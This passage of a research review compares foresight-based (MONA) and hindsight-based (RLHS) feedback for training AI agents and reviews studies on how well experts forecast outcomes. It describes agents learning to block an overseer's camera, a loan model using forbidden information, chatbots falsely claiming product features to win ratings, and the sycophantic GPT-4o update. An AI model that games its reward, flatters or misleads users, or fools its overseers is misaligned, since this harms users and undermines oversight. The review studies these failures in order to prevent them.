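With accurate approval, the one-step agent did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. As errors in the approval grew, short-horizon agents more often failed to push any box into the hole, and good performance required a longer horizon. Even with large errors, Farquhar and colleagues found a horizon at which the agent did well without blocking the camera.

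A one-step agent is very sensitive to error because an error that is tiny compared with the reward for finishing can be large compared with the difference in value between two next steps. A move one step closer to finishing and a move one step further away lead to states whose values differ by only 0.02. If the overseer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, the agent prefers the wrong state 24% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.9, which the researchers also tried, it does so 49% of the time. Similarly, a supervisor who can reliably tell a good launch plan from a bad one may have no idea which of two market surveys the advisor should read next.

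An agent given very noisy approval, with an error of 0.9, was worse at avoiding the camera trick than an agent given no approval, though the latter needed a longer horizon to learn the task. When the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took up to three boxes, longer horizons became safe because the hack took more steps to prepare. A developer of a real system would not know how many steps the worst hack takes and, as Farquhar and colleagues say, would have to guess cautiously.

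This is the most direct test available of how accurate process-based feedback must be, but it covers only errors that are random, average zero and are independent of the agent's behavior. A supervisor who overrates confident writing makes the same error every time, and an agent can learn during training to elicit it. The researchers also found the safe horizons by watching what the agents did, which requires knowing the outcome.

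### A reproduction with a learned overseer

Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's policy exactly in most of the grid experiments, but they also trained a neural network on the same task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the released data from the neural network version. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with the agent blocking the camera in 91.5% of episodes and doing the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. This confirms the published contrast, but the data come from the original runs, which Heath did not repeat at full length. Farquhar and colleagues had also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training removed the behaviour, so MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

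Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned one, which is closer to what a developer would have. Two simple statistical models, fitted to recorded episodes, predicted how likely a move was to belong to intended behaviour and how likely to camera-blocking. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

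The absence of reward hacking proves little here, because an agent that mostly fails has little chance to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. Heath says longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the camera trick back, and suggests the learned approval may have been too weak a signal to train any coherent behaviour.

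### When approval comes from simulated results

Farquhar and colleagues also gave a model the task of assessing loan applications while ignoring one piece of information. It used the information anyway when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not when trained with MONA. The researchers then had a frozen copy of the model finish the task after each first step, and used the quality of its result as the approval for that step. Training was still myopic, but the reward hacking returned. The agent could no longer coordinate its first step with its own later steps, but it could still choose a first step that influenced what the frozen copy did.

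An overseer can thus bring outcomes back into training without observing any real ones. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to form the approval, ordered roughly from most to least safe.

| How the overseer forms the approval | What training can still reward |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | Only steps that the overseer could make use of |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | Steps whose point the overseer can see |
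| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor foresees will pay, even if the overseer never notices them |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | Steps that nudge the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards |

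They expect that having the overseer predict how useful a step will be will often be the right choice, since people can usually evaluate a plan they could not have carried out. The order is conjecture, except for the failure with the frozen copy. The entry on prediction markets raises a problem for anyone who wants accurate approval. Traders betting on whether the advisor's plan will score well have an incentive to notice that its targets are too easy and bet on success accordingly. Their forecast would be correct, but a supervisor who used it would be rewarding the easy targets.

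### Showing evaluators what happened next

Liang and colleagues start from a weakness of foresight. A user who rates advice straight after receiving it relies on beliefs that the advice has just shaped. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after talking to a chatbot, $b$ the user's beliefs about the world at that point, and $P_W$ the beliefs of a separate world model, a program that predicts what will happen. If $\mathrm{EU}(s,z)$ is the utility to expect when the world is really in state $s$ and the user acts on $z$, then

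$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\big[\mathrm{EU}(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}\big[\mathrm{EU}(s,z)\big].$$

The chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, because its words can change the user's beliefs $b$. Its words also affect $z$, and so what the user decides to do, but the hindsight value scores that decision by how the world is likely to be under the world model $P_W$. As long as the conversation is not an input to the world model, the chatbot's words can't change $P_W$. The chatbot's own underlying model can even serve as the world model. Its predictions may be inaccurate, but the chatbot still gains nothing by distorting what it tells the user.

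In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates the user's decision and its result after each conversation. An evaluator sees both before giving feedback.

The main test was a shopping task. A customer chooses among three products, such as televisions, and needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of each product's price and eight features. The customer cannot see the features and has to ask. The customer's utility is

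$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if they buy nothing,}\\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature,}\\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If two 8K televisions cost \$1,438 and \$1,860, a customer gets a utility of 1 from buying the cheaper one and 0.77 from buying the more expensive one.

Liang and colleagues used a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to play the customers and the evaluators. The evaluator compared pairs of conversations from two imaginary shops and picked the one with better service. The team then trained smaller chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons. In one condition, the evaluator chose immediately after the conversations. In the "partial hindsight" condition, it first learned whether the product the customer bought met the requirement. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B under two training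 methods: PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a reward model, and DPO, which trains directly on the comparisons. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction after the conversation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

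With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase gives a negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that did not meet their requirement and would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, a customer bought a \$1,010 television after a chatbot said it had 8K resolution, although the chatbot's product table did not give the resolution.

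Hindsight improved utility even when the simulation was poor. When Llama-2-7B served as its own world model, utility after PPO training was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger model. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Training on the shopping task also affected answers to unrelated questions. On a benchmark of invented facts, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

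### Ratings from real people

Language models had played the customers, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each person completed one of ten shopping scenarios with a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained either with immediate feedback or with partial hindsight. Participants decided what, if anything, to buy and then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

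| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have concluded that the chatbots were about equally good. Participants who gave higher first ratings to the chatbot trained with hindsight tended to get more utility, but there was no significant correlation between first ratings and utility for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback.

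The study is small and simplifies a real shopper's choice. Participants chose questions from a short menu, the chatbots' replies were prepared in advance, and nobody spent their own money on a television. Participants also learned the result immediately, as a single fact, whereas in harder cases the consequences unfold over years.

Liang and colleagues prove a bound that shows how far the simulation would then have to run. If an evaluator sees $N$ steps of consequences and judges them correctly, the unobserved part of the utility is at most $\gamma^{N+1}$ times the largest possible total. With monthly steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit falls to 10% of that total after about 19 years of consequences. A world model can simulate 19 years of a company's operations, but the bound does not guarantee that the simulation is accurate.

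### Which failure each method leaves open

In a direct reply to RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can reduce sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, but they class sycophancy as single-step reward hacking. They argue that hindsight feedback makes multi-step reward hacking more likely, citing their result with the frozen copy. For future systems more capable than people, they consider it safer to use foresight and deal with single-step hacks by improving the oversight.

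The shopping experiment shows how much depends on that improvement. Its immediate feedback was already close to MONA, because the evaluator judged a whole conversation before the purchase and no later result affected the feedback. Training on it still produced a chatbot that misled customers. MONA's theorem allows for this, since the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval.

But Liang and colleagues' hindsight evaluators both judged later than the others and had information the others lacked. A reviewer with the product table could have caught a false claim about screen resolution before any purchase. None of the experiments included such a reviewer, so they do not show that the problem was judging before the consequences were known rather than lacking information about the product. The distinction matters less for a long-term business plan, because a reviewer cannot look up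 what a competitor will charge in five years.

The objection to hindsight feedback applies mainly when the measure of results is wrong. Reward hacking returned with the frozen copy because the measure applied to the simulated results rewarded decisions based on information the model was supposed to ignore. In the shopping task, the customer cared only about the requirement and the price, so the designers wanted the model to steer customers towards purchases that would look good afterwards. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a developer trusts the measure of results more than the overseer's forecast. If a simulation of the business advisor's work ends in reported profits, hindsight feedback will reward plans that make the accounts look better than they should. Foresight feedback will reward the advisor for describing the market too favourably if the overseer has no other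 information about it.

Even when the measure is right, evaluators may see too little of the result. In one test conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only a \$950 model, although a \$770 model also had them. The customer bought the more expensive one and got a utility of 0.81. An evaluator who learned only that the purchase met the requirement had no reason to mark the chatbot down. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, because evaluators learn nothing about the products the customer did not choose. Showing evaluators the whole product table solves this problem in a simulated shop, but in a real decision no one can look up how the rejected options would have turned out.

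Neither paper tested its method on the failure that the other describes. The conversations in RLHS gave the chatbot no later step to prepare for. The overseers in MONA's experiments were a fixed grading model and a table of values with random errors, and the researchers did not examine whether an agent could persuade a person to approve a bad step. In the comments on the blog post, a reader asked whether MONA would just train an agent to fool its judges. The respondent expected the damage to be limited for today's systems, because an overseer who wrongly approves one click can correct the agent at the next. The respondent also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, such as the page that a click opens. This limited hindsight would catch many simple mistakes, but it would not help with a launch plan whose results arrive years later.

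### What foresight costs in capability

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less observed reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, almost by definition, and they do not recommend it for current systems. Their example of what it would lose is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer scoring moves by foresight would probably have marked it down. That would have no benefit in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward might be wrong, a baffling move that scores well could be a discovery or a reward hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

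Two theorems describe how much capability MONA can keep. If the approval matches the ideal step scores described earlier, MONA finds the best policy. If the approval equals the value of each next state under some expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, but it isn't guaranteed to do better. In the earlier example of the template and the customer research, approval based on the present advisor's chances of success favours the template, although research followed by the right analysis would always succeed.

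The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a much greater loss of capability. His essay *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* predates MONA and discusses a closely related proposal by Holden Karnofsky, in which an AI system thinks in isolation and suggests a step. People sometimes audit the step before anyone carries it out, and the audit affects only the training of that step. Byrnes agrees that this would stop training from reinforcing harmful actions that nobody noticed. He also accepts that it would teach the system to make its suggestions look better than they are, which he considers much less dangerous. But he doubts whether such a system could finish a demanding project.

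One reason is that the auditor lacks context. Suppose a system designing an aeroplane proposes emailing a bolt supplier to ask what temperature its factory tempers steel at. An auditor who has not followed the design can't tell whether the question is vital or pointless. Besides recognising a good proposal, the auditor has to find it among perhaps a million that look similar, because the system is not optimising for an aeroplane that flies. Byrnes thinks that a reliable audit would come close to redoing the project.

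He sees a problem with how the system gathers information. A system working on laser sensors might propose buying a \$225 safety standard to settle a question. The purchase is worthwhile only if the system doesn't already have the answer, and the auditor can't tell whether it does. Training can therefore reward requests that look as if they would help, whether or not they would. He adds that the system would never act on an insight its auditors could not follow, such as the one behind AlphaGo's Move 37.

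These arguments imply that foresight feedback tracks usefulness less well as a project gets longer. MONA's experiments with language models had only two steps each, so they offer little evidence either way. Byrnes assumes that future AI will learn mainly by reinforcement, somewhat as people learn during their lives, and warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. He also says that foresight feedback might not make the systems that existed when he wrote any less capable, and might even make them more capable. A language model that has already learned from human writing how engineers run projects may propose the right email without any incentive to make the project succeed. The audit would then only need to preserve that ability.

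### Using hindsight to improve foresight

Two methods from October 2026 use real outcomes to improve a model's forecasts. In *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), an agent chooses an action and, before seeing anything further, predicts whether it will succeed or says it is unsure. The agent answers several times, and the majority answer counts. Once the outcome is known, training reweights that attempt according to whether the outcome was surprising.

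*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) trains a model to forecast how a task will go. Before starting the task, the model is asked what it expects to happen. Afterwards, a copy of the model that has seen lessons from the attempt answers the same question, and training moves the original forecast towards the copy's answer.

Both methods need outcomes, so a developer could not apply them directly to ten-year plans. They might still help MONA, whose weak point is the overseer's foresight. A developer could train an overseer on tasks that finish within days, then use its forecasts as approval on tasks that take years. The overseer would have learned from results, but it would not see the results of the actions it was judging. This approach relies on the comparability condition holding between short and long tasks. It also carries the risk that Farquhar and colleagues see in prediction markets,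 because an overseer that learns to predict success will also learn to predict successful hacks.

### Testing the training method in many simulated worlds

In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025), Adam Kalai, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposes using simulated outcomes to test the procedure that produces a model instead of the finished model. Developers would build many artificial worlds, each with its own training data, simulated inhabitants and a short program that checks whether things have gone wrong. In each world, they would run the whole training procedure from scratch, deploy the resulting model and observe the long-term consequences, which nobody could safely do in reality.

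If the worlds are independent random draws from some distribution, a procedure that fails in a share $p$ of all such worlds will pass $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$ this is about 5%, so 300 passes in a row are good evidence that the procedure fails in less than 1% of such worlds.

MONA and RLHS would both be natural methods to test in simulated worlds. In each world, a developer could train one advisor on foresight and another on simulated hindsight, run the simulated companies for ten years and compare the returns. Unlike RLHS, this test keeps the simulated outcomes it measures out of the reward, so the advisor can't learn to exploit errors in the simulation used to evaluate it. Some of that risk returns if the developer tries many training procedures and keeps the one that scores best, since the high score may partly reflect those errors.

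Kalai's idea has not yet been tested experimentally, and the practical obstacles are large. Each test requires training a model from scratch on synthetic data, and a synthetic world may be too simple to contain the failure that matters. The guarantee also covers only further worlds drawn from the same distribution, so it applies to reality only if the real world could plausibly have been one of them. Kalai argues that a wide range of worlds is more likely to reveal a problem than one careful simulation, which gives no guarantee if it is wrong.

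## How well experts' judgements of plans and forecasts predict results

An overseer who approves a step before its consequences are known is making a forecast. In the grid experiments, Farquhar and colleagues could set the error in that forecast. To measure the error for human experts, researchers have to record a judgement, carry out the plan and compare the judgement with the result. Few have done so, because carrying out plans is expensive. The most thorough attempt concerns ideas for AI research.

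### Forty-three research ideas, scored twice

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) started from ideas that expert reviewers had already scored as written proposals. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as factuality and coding, and each was meant to take no more than three months. Human researchers wrote 19 of them, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, wrote the other 24.

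Each of 43 researchers named the topics they could work on and received a random idea on one of those topics, without learning whether a person or a model had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours building the method, running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from, and each project received four or five reviews. The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

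| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Effectiveness is the most informative row. Before the experiments, the score is a forecast. Afterwards, it is a judgement of the results, where 3 means that the method mostly just matches existing ones and 5 means mixed results. On average, the forecast was almost exactly right for human ideas and nearly two points too high for AI ideas. A funder who relied on the early scores to choose between the two sources would have chosen the AI system, but the results did not support that choice.

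The project reviews did not clearly favor the human ideas either. If all 181 reviews count as separate data points, human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, and when each idea's scores are averaged, none of the differences is significant. Si and colleagues say they lacked the statistical power to confirm the hypothesis they registered in advance. The larger drop in scores for AI ideas is better established (p = 0.003 for effectiveness), because comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes the differences in quality between ideas.

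An average score can be right even if the individual scores don't distinguish good ideas from bad ones. The paper's appendix gives the correlations between the before and after scores.

| Correlation between early and late scores | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |

These correlations are very low, but 43 projects are too few to estimate them precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, and for the 0.02 from about −0.44 to 0.47, so a moderate correlation remains possible. Disagreement between reviewers also lowers the figures. If it makes up half the variance of both average scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would be measured as 0.2. A developer who relies on a few supervisors would face the same noise, though, so the training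 signal would be just as weak.

### Why the scores fell

Changes made while carrying out the ideas seem unlikely to explain the results. The researchers made about three changes to each idea, at similar rates for human and AI ideas, and none altered the core method. The AI proposals did tend to include more work than was feasible. Six of them included human ratings, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. A reviewer of one proposal had praised its plan to recruit native speakers of several languages, and a reviewer of the finished project complained that nobody had checked the outputs by hand. Leaving out all six ideas does not change the conclusions.

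Most of the difference seems to come from what reviewers could see. Reviewers who read only a proposal often scored it on the assumption that the method would work. One wrote "This is pretty hard to predict" and expected a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers who saw results used them, and also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs that the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. A stricter reading of the proposals could have caught some problems, such as one AI idea's reliance on a dataset that does not exist. But even the most careful reader could not have known how well an untested method would perform.

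Selection may also explain part of the gap. According to the team's earlier paper on generating the ideas, the AI system produced thousands of candidates per topic and a language model ranked them, while each human researcher contributed their own idea. Picking the most impressive of many proposals favours those that look better than they are, as in the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 plans.

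*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports a small test of the same weakness. Each of the 26 pairs in the test contained an idea that its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge who saw only the final text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and letting the judge look up related papers did not prevent this.

### Predicting research results with models

A model trained on past results might predict outcomes better than experts do. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of ideas for the same problem from published papers and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool for finding papers. On 1,585 pairs published after the model's training data ended, it picked the better idea 77% of the time. In a separate comparison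 on language processing ideas, it was right 64.4% of the time, while 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, about what guessing would give. Models without the fine-tuning also did no better than chance.

Written ideas therefore contain information about their results that the experts missed. However, the system learned to use that information from thousands of known results, and its accuracy fell to 63.6% on unpublished ideas. Nobody has 6,000 pairs of thirty-year policies with known outcomes, so a developer would have to train on quick results and assume that slow ones are comparable.

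A related test, *TasteVal* (2026), compares models with human experts. The model designs experiments and draws conclusions, and a fixed coding agent runs the experiments. *TasteVal* scores the model on its progress relative to the computing power used. The model sees the result of each experiment before designing the next, whereas an overseer approving a ten-year plan gets no such feedback. A high score would therefore show skill at learning from fast feedback more than foresight.

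Other tests replace the result with something easier to obtain. *TastyBench* (2025) asked models to predict which papers would gather citations faster. The models did poorly, but its creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure of a project's worth. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 research proposals to test whether models can spot unsound methods before anyone spends money on them. They derived the labels from reviewers' opinions.

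*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Expert reviewers who did not know the source rated the AI proposals lower, with the largest gap in expected success and the smallest in presentation. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers had favoured the AI ideas when judging proposals that had not been carried out. The *IdeaTaste* comparison is less even because the human ideas came from papers that had already worked well enough to publish. Its ratings of expected success are also still forecasts.

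### Agreement between experts

Much AI safety research may never have a result to check, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the preferences of experienced safety researchers as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of the researchers in the other pair.

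| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not improve agreement overall. Agreement was clearly above chance only when experts were strongly confident after discussion, which was the case for 65 of the 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. Removing close pairs is a sensible way to build a test, but a supervisor who provides a training signal also has to score the doubtful plans.

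Agreement limits how accurate the experts can be. If two experts each pick the better proposal with probability $q$ and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

If two experts are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, 53% agreement on a two-way choice corresponds to an accuracy of about 62%, and 77% agreement to about 87%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the same agreement means lower accuracy, because more of it comes from cases where both are wrong.

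Recordings of the discussions show where the disagreements came from. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix both. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and 21% from different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. Only results would settle the factual disagreements, and the disagreements over priorities might remain even after the results were known.

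The best model tested in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time. Most others scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Some failures had little to do with judging research. Swapping the order of two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, and models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. On 74 pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

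None of these scores measures who would choose the more successful project. A model that predicted success better than the ten researchers would still lose points whenever its choices differed from theirs. A model could therefore do well on *TasteVal* and badly on *TASTE*.

### Forecasts of interventions and of distant events

Social scientists have tested similar judgements about interventions, with mixed results. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts to forecast how 15 incentives would affect people's effort in a simple online task. The average forecast was quite accurate and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Forecasters with higher academic rank or more citations were not more accurate. Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, tested 54 programmes for getting gym members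 to exercise more. Outside judges failed to predict which would work best. Averaging many supervisors' scores is therefore an easy way to improve accuracy when their errors differ, but the average may still fail to predict results.

All these results arrived within months, and there is much less evidence for horizons of decades. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts were about things that rarely change, such as which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster at longer horizons on the topics where specialists had no advantage at short range.

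This shows that expertise can improve forecasts 25 years ahead, on questions chosen to give forecasters a reasonable chance, but the result rests on few events. Suppose a specialist gives a country a 20% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons and a generalist gives it 5%. Under squared-error scoring, the specialist does better by 0.26 if the country acquires them and worse by 0.04 if it does not, so one correct warning offsets seven false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues tested how much their conclusions depended on such luck by considering alternative histories. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had obtained a bomb before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before then.

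Advice is harder to check than such forecasts, because even after 25 years nobody can see what would have happened without it.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring is meant to reward good forecasts on questions that nobody will ever be able to resolve. Karger, Monrad and their co-authors pay each forecaster for predicting the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters, so the payment can be calculated without knowing the truth. If the groups cannot coordinate, and each expects the other to be skilled and trying hard, a forecaster's best guess about the other group's answer is usually their own best guess about the truth.

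Researchers first tested reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' estimates, on questions that would soon have answers. Forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for being right. The researchers then asked two groups of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, to estimate how many deaths various COVID-19 policies would prevent. The two groups arrived at similar estimates, but this agreement is weaker evidence than the first test, which compared forecasts with actual outcomes.

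A shared error does not reduce that agreement. Let $Y$ be the true answer and let the other group's median be $M = Y + b + e$, where $b$ is an error that skilled forecasters have in common and $e$ is chance with an average of zero. A forecaster who loses money in proportion to $(f - M)^2$ does best by reporting

$$f = \mathbb{E}[M \mid \text{what they know}] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{what they know}] + \mathbb{E}[b \mid \text{what they know}].$$

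Suppose a mandate would prevent 20% of deaths, but an influential early study has convinced almost everyone that the figure is 35%. The two groups report 34% and 36%, so they look reliable. A forecaster who has found the mistake in the study would still be paid more for answering 35%, because an honest answer of 20% would be marked as 15 points off. The payment can therefore discourage forecasters from correcting the group's error.

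Forecasters who do well on questions that resolve may still share mistakes on questions that never do. On short-term questions, forecasters find out when they are wrong, so a skilled group can correct its common mistakes over the years. They get no such feedback on questions that never resolve, so their common mistakes there go uncorrected.

Even forecasters with excellent records can make the same mistakes as each other. In a tournament that Karger and others ran in 2022, superforecasters put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and subject experts put it at 8.6%, as the Forecasting Research Institute later reported. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. One unexpected result does not prove a probability wrong, but both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests. Rewarding people for matching either group's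 forecasts would have taught them to underestimate this progress too.

The choice of group also matters. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Under reciprocal scoring, the best-scoring answer would differ about eightfold depending on which group the forecaster had to predict, and the method gives no way to tell which group is more accurate. A business advisor trained to predict a panel's verdict would have the same problem, although a new panel with different training and sources would at least remove errors specific to the old one.

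### Accountability for process or for results

Psychologists have also studied how people's judgement changes when they expect to be assessed on how they decided (process accountability) or on how things turned out (outcome accountability). In most early experiments, people did better under process accountability. For instance, in *Deescalation strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw found that people who expected to be assessed on their decision process put less extra money into a failing product.

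Whether process accountability improves judgement more than outcome accountability depends on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) had people predict a quantity from several cues. Process accountability produced better judgements when the effects of the cues simply added up, but not when the cues interacted. De Langhe and colleagues explain that having to justify a process encourages people to work out a rule for each cue, which does not help if the effect of one cue depends on another. Cues often interact in a product launch, where strong demand does not lead to sales if the regulator refuses approval.

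In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. All the accountable groups did better than the group accountable for neither. Forecasters accountable for accuracy beat those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over the ten months. But accountability for reasoning led forecasters to share more useful knowledge, which made other people's forecasts more accurate. Those accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable for reasoning alone, and they shared knowledge better than those accountable for accuracy alone.

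We would expect the gap to grow if good practice has to change with the world but the idea of good reasoning stays fixed. The experiment is the closest human parallel to the choice between process-based and outcome-based feedback, and it favours outcome-based feedback when outcomes can be observed. But the forecasters knew they would be assessed and could decide how to respond, whereas training changes a model's behaviour directly. The tournament questions also resolved, so the experiment measures how much accuracy is lost under process accountability, but not how well process accountability works when nobody can be held to a result. For those cases, the comparison with no accountability is more relevant, and process accountability did better.

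### When a wrong answer has a reasonable process

Judging a process takes skill, and people can get it wrong even when there is a definite answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that uses a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action and screenshots. They ran three studies with 12 participants each, all of whom worked at a large technology company or had experience with such agents.

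In the first, people supervised the agent while it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent didn't find the youth price and estimated instead. Three of the participants in those six attempts noticed, but none of them got the right figure.

The second study compared ways of summarising an agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A text summary cited a screenshot for each claim. A specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants always saw the agent's answer and had to decide whether it was correct.

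| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 100% |

Six of the 12 participants said they had accepted at least one wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote of a wrong answer, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." The flowchart made this mistake easiest, because a sensible sequence of actions can contain a wrong date or a price from the wrong page. The comparison between summaries is only suggestive, because each came with different tasks and the difference between 39% and 65% is six judgements out of 23.

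Participants also used the process to catch errors, such as a criterion the agent had skipped, and some felt lost with the specification and went back to the full record, so hiding the process would not solve the problem. Seeing the agent's assumptions, which a list of completed actions leaves out, did help. For the business advisor, this suggests asking supervisors to check a plan against stated requirements and question its assumptions, instead of rating whether the approach seems sound.

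In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new interface they had based on these lessons. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

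## Ratings and evaluations of deployed AI products compared with later outcomes

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The update had passed the company's checks, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains which of them supported release and what they missed.

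### An update that users liked

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI runs it on sets of test questions and has experts talk to it, then compares it with the old version among a small number of live users in an A/B test. The new version did well on the test questions, including those about behaviour. Users in the A/B test also seemed to like it, judging by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Some experts said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI had not asked the experts to look for it. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

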